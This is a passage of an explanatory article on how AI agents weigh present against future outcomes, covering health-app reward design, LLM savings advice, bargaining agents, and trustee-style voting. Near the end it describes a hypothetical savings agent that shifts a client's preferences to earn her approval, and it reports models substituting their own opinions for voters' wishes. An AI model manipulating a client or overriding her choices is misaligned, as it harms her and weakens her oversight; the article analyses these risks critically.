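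In an invented example, a suggestion adds 0.15 to the reward (about 16% more steps) when the dosage X is zero, and 0.02 less for each unit of dosage. If the app sends suggestions at a fraction p of decisions, the dosage settles around 20p, so each suggestion adds about 0.15 − 0.4p. One more suggestion also lowers the total value of later ones by 0.4p without discounting, or by about 0.12p with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per decision.

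| What the app counts | Share of decisions with a suggestion | Benefit of each suggestion | Total benefit per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the next half hour | 38% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Later effects, γ = 0.9 | 29% | 0.036 | 1.0 |
| Later effects, γ = 1 | 19% | 0.075 | 1.4 |

The short-sighted app keeps sending suggestions until they hardly work. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the app does much better but still sends too many, because at five decisions a day, an effect a week away gets only 2.5% of its full weight.

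Yet γ = 0.9 gave the most walking in all three rounds of the team's simulations, ahead of 0.95, the highest value they tried. The example assumes that the app knows the effects exactly. A real app has to estimate them from noisy step counts, and a lower γ makes those estimates less variable.

### What HeartSteps achieved

In simulations based on the first trial's participants, the algorithm produced a higher total reward than a standard short-sighted one for 29 of 37 people. This is encouraging, but the test favoured the algorithm because both it and the simulation were built on the same assumption about how people tire of suggestions. The two algorithms also modelled ordinary walking differently, so some of the gain may not come from counting future burden.

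The first eight people in the second trial's pilot averaged 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than in their first week, when the app sent no suggestions. Seven of the eight improved. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of the app's other features or of joining a study.

Results from two of these people showed weaknesses in the burden estimate. One responded well at first, then less from about July 10, after receiving many suggestions. The app didn't clearly reduce its suggestions until July 16. For the other, the estimated benefit of a suggestion fell below zero, but the chance of receiving one stayed between 20% and 40%, which meant one to two a day if she was always available. Liao and colleagues considered this too many and began revising the algorithm.

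*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) reports four deployments of HeartSteps, across which the people, the technology and the content of the messages changed. An estimate of how much prompts burden people in one deployment may therefore be inaccurate for the next.

### A burden cost fixed in advance

Oralytics makes only two decisions a day, for 70 days, so it has 140 chances to learn about each patient. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) judged this too little data for a full long-range model. They chose a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks the action with the best immediate reward in the current situation, and changed the reward to include a charge for future harm:

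R = Q − C.

Q is the number of seconds of brushing, minus any seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. C is zero if the app sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, C is the sum of two possible charges:

- 100 if the patient's recent brushing quality averages over 111 seconds and she has received prompts at more than about 50% of recent decisions
- 100 if she has received prompts at more than about 80% of recent decisions, however well she brushes

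Both averages cover the last 14 decisions and give more weight to recent ones. A patient who received a prompt at each of the last seven decisions and at none of the seven before has a prompt average of 0.63. If the prompts had come at the earlier seven decisions instead, her average would be 0.37.

Now suppose she averages 120 seconds of good brushing, and a prompt would raise tonight's total to 130. The prompt would be better by 10 seconds if there were no penalty for sending it, but the penalty lowers its score to 130 − 100 = 30. Not prompting scores 120, so the app should not send the prompt.

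Whether 100 is the right penalty depends on how much the prompt would reduce later brushing. If it halved the benefit of a patient's next seven prompts, from 10 seconds each to 5, she would lose 35 seconds of brushing, and the app would be right not to send it. But on an evening when she would probably forget to brush, the prompt might add 50 seconds. Sending it would then leave her 15 seconds better off overall, and the penalty of 100 would still count against it.

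In practice, the penalty is less abrupt than this because the software subtracts it from the rewards the algorithm learns from, and the algorithm fits a linear model to those rewards. The fit spreads some of the penalty to similar situations just below the thresholds and reduces it somewhat above them.

The team had no data on habituation when it designed the penalty for prompting, because its two earlier brushing studies had sent no messages. It simulated patients whose response to prompts shrank by 20%, 50% or 100% after too many of them. An algorithm with no penalty did worst in every simulation. However, the simulated patients became habituated at the same thresholds that triggered the penalty. The simulations could help the team choose the size of the penalty if patients behaved that way, but couldn't test whether real patients do.

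### The Oralytics trial

The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 72 of them, because a fault had spoiled the other seven people's data. The algorithm updated one shared model each week with everyone's results. In later simulations, the shared model produced only about a third of a second more brushing per session than separate models for each patient.

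The researchers checked whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help or had only followed random patterns. They simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no advantage in a given situation, then compared the algorithm's estimates for that situation with those from the real trial. The evidence suggested that prompts helped in the evening when patients had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. Prompts didn't help in the morning when patients had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third situation, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

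These estimates come from rewards that already include the penalty for prompting, so a negative estimate doesn't prove that a prompt failed to improve brushing. The paper also leaves the trial's preplanned main analysis to later work, so it doesn't establish how much the prompts improved brushing overall.

A later analysis found that prompts might also fail because many arrive after the person has already brushed. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 participants. The app had scheduled their prompts using the brushing times they gave at the start. Of 3,319 prompts, 1,808 fell in a half-day when the person also brushed, and 47.6% of those arrived after the brushing. Only about 29% of all prompts came before a brushing session in the same half-day.

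A prompt that arrives after a patient has finished her session can annoy her and is too late to improve that session. Late prompts also make habituation harder to identify. If her routine gradually moves earlier, more prompts arrive late and their measured benefit falls, even if she is not tired of them. A researcher who sees a declining effect should therefore check whether it also declines among prompts that arrive in time.

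Gullapalli and colleagues tested a method that predicts when each person will brush and schedules a prompt before then. The share of brushing sessions with a scheduled time in the preceding three hours rose from 43% to 54%, including scheduled times when the app sent nothing. These figures measure timing, not whether people brushed better. An ongoing randomized trial now uses the method, and the researchers call its early results consistent.

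The next Oralytics trial is designed to test the lasting effect of the whole system. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 230 participants, a start date of January 2026 and an end date of September 2027. Everyone gets an electronic toothbrush and an app that records brushing, but only one group gets coaching. The main outcome is the change in brushing over 19 weeks, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*.

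### Who decides what a prompt costs

In Oralytics, experts on the research team set the thresholds, and the team chose penalties of 100 after running simulations. Patients didn't set either. The best values depended on which patients the team wanted to help. In the simulations, the patients who brushed least did better with no penalty at the 50% threshold, while the average patient often did better with one. The 2022 paper describes 100 as a compromise that the team would reconsider before the trial.

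Setting the penalty for each prompt by hand kept the algorithm simple and stable. It also let the team specify the algorithm before the trial, which makes the result easier to replicate. But the team could not adjust the penalty for individual patients, so a patient who welcomes daily reminders faces the same thresholds as one who is about to delete the app. HeartSteps estimates the penalty for each person, but it reacted slowly in the pilot, which shows that estimation has problems too. Its designers also chose by hand how quickly the dosage fades.

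Setting the penalty for prompting too high can also keep an app from collecting the data that would reveal the mistake, because the app sends fewer prompts. In the Oralytics trial, three-quarters of the time, the patient had received prompts at no more than about 45% of recent decision points. The trial therefore has relatively little data on heavy prompting, where the penalties were meant to matter most. The new trial compares coaching with no coaching, so it won't show whether the penalty was too high either. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to a low or a high penalty and comparing their brushing after several months.

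The formula's penalty for prompting covers only the harm that prompts do to later brushing, so it leaves out the annoyance of a patient who hates the messages but keeps brushing well. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* notes that a HeartSteps reward could include how people feel about physical activity or how much they use the app. Asking patients how many prompts they are willing to receive would be simpler and would give them some say in the trade-off.

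The Oralytics software could also keep prompting someone who had lost interest. It prepared a new schedule every morning, but the phone downloaded it only when the patient opened the app. If she stopped opening it, the phone kept using the last schedule it had downloaded, regardless of what the algorithm had learned since. Reusing the old schedule made the trial robust to network failures, but it also meant the algorithm's penalty for burdening patients couldn't reduce prompts to someone who had stopped opening the app, one of the clearest signs of disengagement.

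### When the patient is impatient

A helper may also need to predict whether the patient will act without a prompt. People often seem to discount future rewards hyperbolically, with a weight of 1/(1 + kD) after a delay D, but exponential discounting is much easier to plan with. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a helper needs the hyperbolic model when the person it helps discounts that way.

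In the simulation, people choose between a large, distant goal, such as recovering through physical therapy, and a smaller, closer distraction, such as television. A prompt temporarily makes a person more patient. The app can err by failing to prompt someone who needs it, or by prompting someone who would have pursued the goal anyway.

The researchers derive an exponential discount factor that avoids the first mistake under simplified conditions:

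γ = 1/(1 + k).

For a patient who discounts hyperbolically, a reward loses the largest share of its value in the first step of delay, when its weight falls from 1 to 1/(1 + k). An exponential model that reduces the weight by this same proportion at every step never overestimates her patience. It may underestimate her patience, causing the app to send extra prompts, though fewer than it would send with an older approximation, γ = e⁻ᵏ.

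Suppose a patient discounts future rewards hyperbolically, with k = 1 per step, and therapy brings a reward of 1 after three steps. She values that reward at 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. A helper that assumes she discounts exponentially predicts a value of 0.5³ = 0.125 if it uses γ = 0.5, and about 0.05 if it uses γ = e⁻¹.

| Value of television now | What she does without a prompt | Helper with γ = 0.5 | Helper with γ = e⁻¹ |
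|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Watches television | Sends a needed prompt | Sends a needed prompt |
| 0.2 | Does her therapy | Sends a needless prompt | Sends a needless prompt |
| 0.1 | Does her therapy | Sends nothing | Sends a needless prompt |

The hyperbolic model would get all three cases right. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, a helper using this model did as well as one with perfect information, as long as it was told how the person's actions led from one situation to another. When the helper had to learn this from experience, it earned more using the exponential model with γ = 1/(1 + k). The hyperbolic model still predicted people's values more accurately, but the helper using it missed more of the prompts they needed.

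In the example, if the helper wrongly assumes that therapy pays off after two steps, therapy has a predicted value of 0.33 under the hyperbolic model. That is more than the 0.3 for television, so the helper predicts that she will do her therapy and sends no prompt. The exponential model gives a more pessimistic estimate of 0.25, so the helper still sends the prompt despite its mistake about the delay.

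The hyperbolic model is therefore most useful when the path to the goal is well known, and the exponential one is a reasonable starting point when data is scarce. When the goal was close, learning γ from the person's behaviour did worse than using a fixed value, but the gap shrank for more distant goals. Moore and colleagues suggest starting with 1/(1 + k) and adjusting it as more data comes in.

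Both models need an estimate of k. The researchers suggest getting it from Kirby's questionnaire, but that measures patience about money, and someone willing to wait for $75 may still skip tonight's exercises. The experiments used values of k from 0.1 to 5 per step, whereas Kirby's typical adult had a k of 0.013 per day. Unless each step lasts more than a week, the simulated people were more impatient than that adult. They also never reversed their preferences as a reward approached, so the experiments can't test the effect of prompting a patient on Sunday to commit to exercising on Monday.

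The preference for extra prompts depends on another penalty set by hand. The helper earned 1 when the person reached the goal, lost 1 when she chose the distraction and lost 0.1 for each prompt. The simulations also assumed that prompts stay equally effective however often they are repeated. If needless prompts weaken later ones, as the HeartSteps trial suggests, a cautious helper could make the patient less responsive by the time she needs a prompt. Adding a dosage like the one in HeartSteps to the simulated people would show how much habituation it takes before the more accurate hyperbolic model becomes the better choice.

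## Whose patience applies when an agent bargains, saves or votes for someone

An agent that manages savings has to compare a client's spending this year with her spending decades from now. If it invests $1,000 at 4% a year after inflation, she will have $3,243 in 30 years. To a client who discounts future money at 3% a year, that sum is worth $1,336 today, so saving leaves her $336 better off. To a client who discounts at 6%, it is worth $565, so saving costs her $435. Whether the agent saves the money therefore depends on the discount rate it assumes for her.

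The agent only needs to know whether the rate is above or below 4%. It could ask the client whether she would give up $1,000 of spending this year to spend $3,243, at today's prices, in 30 years. It should also ask why, because a rate of 6% can have several causes. She may expect to be much richer by then, she may have a loan at 6% interest, or she may dislike waiting. If the loan is the reason, saving may suit her once she has repaid it.

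A discount rate from a questionnaire about small sums would be a poor substitute for asking the person. With Kirby's typical k of 0.013 a day, $3,243 in 30 years is worth about $23 today. Even the lower k of 0.0016 that Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured for Claude and Gemini makes it worth only about $175. An agent using either figure would not save for a retirement 30 years away.

### Advice on retirement saving

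When people ask for financial advice in their own words, language models recommend far more saving than those questionnaire rates would imply. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write the prompts they would use to get help with spending and investing. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each year of each life, a program picked a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment, inserted the simulated person's own figures and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model turned the written advice into amounts to spend and invest, and the program then randomly drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns.

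To summarize the advice, the researchers looked for the yearly discount factor that would bring a standard economic model of saving closest to the wealth and investments that the advice produced.

| Prompts | Model | Yearly discount factor | Weight of satisfaction 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by respondents | GPT-5.2 | 1.034 | 2.7 |
| Written by respondents | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.032 | 2.6 |
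| Written by respondents | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.054 | 4.8 |
| Structured, written by the researchers | GPT-5.2 | 0.990 | 0.74 |

A factor above 1 means that the advice treats satisfaction as more important the later it comes. A person can still discount future money under such a factor, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already spends more. With a factor of 1.034 and the risk aversion that the researchers estimated for GPT-5.2's advice, a person whose spending grows by 1% a year would discount money at about 2%. That factor is still unusually high for a model of saving, and Choukhmane and colleagues call it unrealistic.

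Much of this apparent patience may come from rules of thumb. Nearly a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings, a limit that human advisers often use. When simulated people lost their jobs, their incomes fell by about half and their recommended spending fell by a similar share, although most had enough savings to cover the gap. A patient planner would have spent some of what it had saved for bad times. The discount factor describes the wealth these rules produce, but it doesn't predict the model's advice in a particular year.

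The structured prompt listed the person's finances, stated what returns to expect and asked for professional planning in the client's interest. It lowered the implied factor from 1.034 to 0.990, even though the people being advised were the same. In ordinary prompts, mentioning financial hardship lowered the recommended saving rate by about 10 percentage points, which is sensible. But the model also recommended lower saving rates to people who hadn't used AI for financial guidance before, and nothing suggests that they cared less about their retirement.

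Choukhmane and colleagues offer two possible justifications for such patient advice. People may want to leave money to their heirs, though few respondents mentioned this. Or the model may set a high target because people usually save less than they are told to. Suppose an adviser thinks a client with an income of $60,000 should save 10% of it, but expects her to save only two-thirds of any amount recommended. The adviser would then recommend 15% so that she saves 10%. If an agent moves the money itself, however, she saves the full 15%, which is $3,000 a year more than the adviser intended. Developers who turn an advice model into an agent that acts on its own advice therefore need to remove any allowance for people not following it.

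Many people would still benefit from saving more. In every age group, over 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, whereas nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice exactly. It also leaves out decisions about housing and debt, and paying off high-interest debt often helps a household more than investing.

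### Bargaining with a different patience

In a negotiation, a company can gain by giving its agent a patience that differs from its own. A side that can afford to wait can turn down a poor offer, so the other side has to offer more. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how much more, for two sides that take turns proposing how to divide a sum. Let b be the share a buyer keeps when she proposes, s the share the seller keeps when he proposes, and δ each side's discount factor for one round of delay. The buyer has to offer the seller exactly what he could get by refusing and proposing next, and the seller has to do the same for her:

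1 − b = δ_seller × s  and  1 − s = δ_buyer × b.

Solving these gives

b = (1 − δ_seller) / (1 − δ_buyer × δ_seller).

If the buyer and seller both have a discount factor of 0.9, a buyer who makes the first offer gets 53% of the surplus. If the buyer's factor is 0.4 and the seller's is still 0.9, the buyer gets only 16%. A company in a hurry to buy would therefore like the seller to believe that it could wait. In this theory both sides agree immediately, so the company can pretend to be patient without actually having to wait.

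In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), language models took 2.98 rounds on average to negotiate a supply contract, when theory predicted 1.25. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate with each other 9,840 times. The seller could make a product for 30 and the buyer could resell it for 60, but only the buyer knew whether customers would want about 80 units or about 40. The agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for at most ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Each agent's instructions stated both sides' discount factors.

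Liang and Xu distinguish the discount factor in the agent's prompt from the real cost of delay to the company the agent represents. The two can differ because an exchange of messages takes seconds, while the company's cost depends on factors such as its approval procedures and how soon it needs the goods. The company can write any discount factor in the prompt, even though it can't easily change its real cost of delay.

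An agent prompted with a higher discount factor, meaning more patience, tends to win a larger share, but the talks also last longer. They averaged 3.39 rounds when both sides had a factor of 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. A buyer can gain by understating her patience. Suppose her real factor is 0.9. If she gives her agent the same factor, it earns her 800 in round four, which is worth 800 × 0.9³, or 583, to her. If she gives it 0.7, it settles for 700 in round two, which is worth 700 × 0.9, or 630.

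To find out which setting worked best, the researchers gave one side's agent a factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 while the other side kept 0.9. They then valued each result using the principal's real factor. "Matching" in the table means putting the real factor in the prompt. There are 36 combinations of model, level of demand and which side proposes first.

| Real factor | Side | Matching was best in | Best setting on average | Average possible gain over matching |
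|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 20 of 36 | Match for 4 models, understate for 5 | 75 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 26 of 36 | Match for all 9 | 18 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 13 of 36 | Match for 4 models, overstate for 3, understate for 2 | 41 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 11 of 36 | Overstate for 7 models, match for 2 | 67 |

The companies in the experiment could share about 2,160 when demand was high and 960 when it was low, so a gain of 75 is about 5% of the average. The gain was much larger with some models. A buyer whose real discount factor was 0.9 but who put 0.7 in the prompt earned 278 more with GPT-4o-mini and 234 more with GPT-5-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, shorter negotiations may have helped partly by leaving fewer chances for mistakes, since that model accepted a loss-making contract in more than a third of its negotiations in the main experiment.

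The average gains in the table are probably too high. For each combination, the researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, and each setting had only 15 negotiations, so some settings came out best by luck. Statistical tests confirmed that payoffs depend on the setting. A company using this method should choose a setting in one set of simulated negotiations and measure the gain in another.

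More seriously, a real supplier might not believe the number. In the experiment, each agent's instructions presented the other side's patience as a fact. If every buyer could claim a factor of 0.9 without consequence, a sensible seller would ignore the claim. Liang and Xu didn't test negotiations in which patience is hidden, or in which both principals choose their prompts strategically. The agents also responded to patience less than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, buyers got 40% of the gains instead of the predicted 13% or so. When the buyer was much more patient, they got 71% instead of 91%.

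The factors in the experiment also imply much steeper discounting than the cost of waiting for money does. If each round took a week, a factor of 0.9 would reduce a payment due in a year to less than half of 1% of its value, whereas a company that discounts at 10% a year has a weekly factor of about 0.998. Factors as low as 0.7 make sense only when delay causes other losses, such as empty shelves. Liang and Xu describe them as a stress test, not a measurement of anyone's time preference.

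A discount factor in a bargaining agent's prompt that differs from the company's own isn't necessarily a fault. To check, an auditor has to value the agreements at the company's real cost of delay and compare them with what other settings would have earned. But the setting should apply only to the timing of offers. If the agent also chooses between a cheap supplier and a reliable one, an instruction to act impatiently could lead it to make a bad choice that affects the company for years.

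### Voting as a delegate or as a trustee

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether a representative should be a delegate, who votes as the people she represents would, or a trustee, who votes for what she judges to be good for them. Edmund Burke argued for the trustee role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgment as well as his effort. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both roles with language models. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models then voted on a range of policies on behalf of each one.

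As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes vote and after a no vote, on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. A formula then combined the scores for each option:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

The trustee chose the option with the higher U. The weight α is a discount factor for five-year periods, and it can decide the vote just as the client's rate decided whether to save $1,000. Suppose a model scores a yes vote at 40 in the first period, 50 in the second and 60 in each of the remaining four, and a no vote at 60 in the first period and 50 in each period after that. With α = 0.9 (a discount rate of about 2.1% a year), yes wins by about 8 points. With α = 0.8 (about 4.6% a year), no wins by about 1 point.

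In a simpler version, the model gave each option one short-term and one long-term score, and the formula was

U = w × short-term score + (1 − w) × long-term score.

The paper uses α for this weight too, but a high value favors the short term here and the long term in the other formula.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of each policy, without describing a voter. On contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, they measured how often the votes agreed with that default opinion.

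| Votes on contested policies | Agreed with the model's opinion as delegate | Agreed as long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| For Republicans, all models | 19% | 62% |
| For Independents, all models | 78% | 81% |
| For Democrats, all models | 92% | 86% |
| For people earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
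| For people earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

The models' own opinions leaned liberal, so the trustee changed Republicans' votes most. Some votes, however, moved away from the model's own opinion. On the minimum wage, agreement between Claude Sonnet's votes and its own opinion fell from 36% to 28%. On considering race and gender in hiring and admissions, agreement for Claude Haiku fell from 57% to 26%.

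The trustee agreed with experts more often than the delegate did on five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination, free trade and carbon emissions. Support for limiting emissions rose from 75% of votes as a delegate to nearly 100% as a trustee. Agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% in votes cast on behalf of Republicans, and from 79% to 88% in those cast on behalf of people on low incomes. Only GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts slightly less on average as a trustee, because its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

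This improvement is weaker evidence for the trustee than it seems. On every topic with an expert consensus, each model's own opinion agreed with the experts. A trustee that voted for the model's opinion would therefore have looked wise on these topics and biased on the contested ones. To tell good judgment from bias, researchers would need topics on which the model's opinion is wrong and careful thought about the voter's future would correct it.

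Changing the time weights also can't settle many of the contested questions. Someone who wants stricter limits on abortion usually wants them for moral reasons, not because she gives too little weight to her life in 20 years. A score for how well off she will be leaves those reasons out. The voters are also imaginary, so nobody can ask them whether the delegate predicted their votes correctly or whether they would accept the trustee's reasons.

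### Following wishes or serving interests

There are good reasons for an agent to do what its principal asks. She lives with the result, and she knows many things about her life that she never told the agent. She can check today whether the agent followed her instructions, but checking a claim about her long-term interests would take years. The voting experiment suggests an agent that overrides people's wishes will mostly override the people who disagree with it. Fulay and colleagues add that trustee-like systems could give a few companies a lot of power over decisions. If millions of people use the same model, its mistakes about what is good for them would all push in the same direction.

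People often ask for something without knowing what it will lead to. A financial adviser has to consider a client's capacity for risk, which depends partly on when she will need the money, as well as her willingness to take it. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models base their investment advice mainly on the client's stated tolerance for risk and give little weight to the rest of her situation. If a client says she is comfortable with risk but needs her money for a house next year, an agent that follows her stated preference could serve her badly by putting most of it in shares. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which agreed with users too readily, also shows the danger of treating a user's immediate wishes as final. Acting on those wishes also raises a question of fairness to the client's future self, who will live with the consequences of a choice she had no say in.

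Part of this disagreement goes away if the agent separates predicting outcomes from weighing them. An agent is usually better than its client at calculating that $1,000 becomes $3,243 in 30 years, and it should correct her if she expects $1,500. She should decide whether the later sum is worth $1,000 now. The trustee in the voting experiment combined the two questions in a single score. When a model gives a policy 60 points instead of 50, nobody can tell how much of the difference is a prediction about the voter's income and how much is an opinion about what makes a life go well. The model's opinions would have less influence if it predicted things the voter could check, such as her income and health under each policy, and let her weigh them.

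Developers influence how an assistant handles such cases through the rules they publish for their models. Anthropic released a new version of its rules for Claude, called a constitution, on January 21, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). Anthropic says the document is central to training and directly shapes Claude's behavior, though Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. When it introduced an earlier version, it described one section as balancing users' autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse, and said people should be free to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. In a more recent account of the Model Spec, OpenAI argues that people need to know which trade-offs a model's rules contain so they can question them.

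A general rule about balancing autonomy and harm doesn't determine which discount rate a savings agent should use. It may stop the agent from helping someone ruin herself, but most decisions about timing risk far less than ruin, such as a loss of $336 or $435. A developer can check how its rules affect these decisions with the *EconEvals* test of whether a model applies a user's stated discount rate. The model should recommend the 30-year investment to a client with a 3% discount rate and advise against it for a client with a 6% rate.

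### People who reverse their plans

Following a client's wishes is harder when she wants one thing on Sunday and another on Monday. An agent that learns from her behavior may then draw the wrong conclusions about what she wants. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman studied this problem in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), using simple maps on which a person walks to lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop she passes on the way. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

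Both discount hyperbolically, giving something d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kd). In an example with invented numbers, k is 1, the donut shop is three steps away and the café is five. A donut brings 10 when she eats it and −8 one step later, a total of 2. The café brings 5 and then another 5, a total of 10.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 | 10 − 8/2 = 6 |
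| Café, short route | 5/6 + 5/7 = 1.5 | 5/3 + 5/4 = 2.9 |
| Café, seven-step detour | 5/8 + 5/9 = 1.2 | – |

Alice takes the short route to the café because, when she sets off, the café is worth 1.5 to her and the donut 0.9. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café 2.9, so she changes her mind. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee this. Beth is sophisticated. She knows that the short route will end in a donut, worth 0.9 to her at the start, so she takes the detour to the café, worth 1.2.

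A program that assumes people always act consistently would infer that whoever eats more donuts prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' program instead calculated how likely many different combinations of tastes, beliefs, patience and foresight were to produce the observed walks. They gave it three walks by one person, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café by way of the detour. It calculated a 59% chance that she preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same walks, 54% inferred that she preferred the café.

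These figures show how uncertain such inferences are. The walker may also have taken the long way round because they were heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. When the researchers didn't say what the walker knew, both the program and the human judges rated mistaken beliefs as a more likely explanation than temptation. An agent should therefore ask before concluding that its client has a weakness to manage.

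The method also involves a value judgment, because it treats the undiscounted totals, 10 for the café and 2 for the donut, as what the person really wants and the pull of the donut as a bias. That is plausible for a smoker who wishes she could quit. But someone else could reasonably say that she enjoys donuts and that eating at the café was just an ideal she never cared much about, and the calculation can't show whether she is right.

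Beth's detour is better evidence because she accepted a longer walk to follow it. She chose to limit what she could do later, which economists call self-binding or precommitment. A navigation agent that only minimized distance would undo her plan by sending her past the donut shop. An agent that respected the plan would keep her on the long route, and the only view it would need of what is good for her is the one she acted on.

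People could bind themselves through an agent by requiring long enough notice of any change to its instructions. In the earlier example, the person with a k of 0.05 a day plans to wait for 120 rather than take 100 a week earlier, but changes her mind once the 100 is less than 15 days away. If the agent requires only seven days' notice, she can still switch when the 100 is between 15 and 7 days away. If it requires at least 15 days, the deadline for switching passes before she wants to switch. An agent could estimate the necessary notice from how far ahead she has reversed similar plans before.

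In a white paper described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Michael Schrage proposes that people write an "Agent Charter", which states which of their interests the agent represents, what it may decide alone and what it must bring back to them. He adds "Reflective Escrow", in which the agent holds a proposed decision and its reasoning for review before acting. His example is a finance chief who wants time to test her assumptions before an earnings call, but at midnight just wants 17 open decisions off her desk. An agent told to clear the queue would give her what she wants at midnight at the expense of the careful review she also wants. Schrage argues that most agents currently serve what the user wants at the moment of typing. His proposal is theoretical, and he doesn't test whether people who use a charter make better decisions.

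Self-binding has a drawback, because someone who wants to break her own rule may know something she didn't know when she made it. If a client locks her savings away in January and loses her job in March, wanting to withdraw them isn't a lapse of will. The rule therefore needs exceptions that depend on events, such as a missed salary payment, and not only on how much she wants the money. Another difficulty is that naive people like Alice don't ask for such rules, because they don't expect to be tempted. If an agent has watched a client abandon the same plan three times, it could show her the record and offer a notice period while the next temptation is still far enough away for her to want one. The agent should accept her decision if she declines.

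### When the agent changes the client's patience

An agent may also change the preferences it is supposed to follow. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI* that people become less patient when they think an AI is advising them. The AI label makes them think of fast processing, which makes delays feel longer.

In one experiment described in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), people imagined booking a vacation with either a human specialist or a chatbot. Both groups waited 20 seconds for a reply, then chose between a $30 rebate immediately and a $35 rebate in four weeks. The chatbot group chose the $30 significantly more often and said four weeks felt further away.

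This can happen without any change in a person's discount rate. Someone with a k of 0.0055 a day values $35 in 28 days at $30.33 now, so she waits for it instead of taking $30 today. If the 28 days feel like 35, she values it at $29.35 and takes the $30. Only people whose k is close to the break-even point of about 0.006 would switch because of such a small distortion.

Three results support this explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers said the AI took extra time to analyze the data, when the advice arrived without a wait, and when the offer gave a date, such as October 17, instead of "one month". A company could therefore avoid much of the problem by having its agent state dates.

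Two other experiments suggest that "impatience" doesn't fully describe the result. People who waited for an AI were more likely to prefer a food benefit that paid less each week for 15 weeks over one that paid more each week for nine. They also preferred shorter car loans with higher monthly payments, although an impatient borrower would normally want to put payments off. Both choices make sense if long periods feel even longer to them, because a lasting benefit then becomes more attractive and a lasting debt less so. In 2022, people who used LendingTree, a service whose algorithm selects loan offers, also took shorter car loans than the industry average. They may have differed from other borrowers in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the algorithm was the cause.

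If an agent measures a client's patience during its own conversation with her, it may record impatience that it helped to create. It could then plan her savings around that measurement for years. The client should answer questions about her patience away from the agent, and the questions should use dates instead of lengths of time.

An agent can have a much larger effect if its reward depends on the client's later approval. Suppose she discounts at 3% when she starts using a savings agent, and a year of its messages about enjoying life raises her rate to 6%. The agent then spends the $1,000 on something she wants now. This leaves her $435 better off by her new rate, so she rates the agent highly, but $336 worse off by her old one. Asking for the rating later doesn't help, because the agent has already changed the preferences she uses to judge it. Training can reinforce such messages even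 if nobody intended them to manipulate her, because clients with changed preferences are easier to please.

No choice of rate avoids this problem completely. Judging the agent by the client's original rate removes its incentive to change her, but holds her to a view she may have good reason to give up, for example after a serious illness. Judging it by her current rate gives it credit for any change it can bring about. A third standard is what she would want if she were better informed and had more time to think, which Fulay and colleagues trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition. But someone has to estimate that, and if a model does, its own biases can affect the estimate, as they did in the trustee votes.

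A developer can at least test whether the agent is causing the change. The developer could give a random half of new clients the agent's full range of messages and the other half only their account figures, then ask both groups the same dated questions before they start and a year later. A difference between the groups after a year would come from the messages and not from age, income or events in the news.

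## Estimating and overseeing effects that arrive years later

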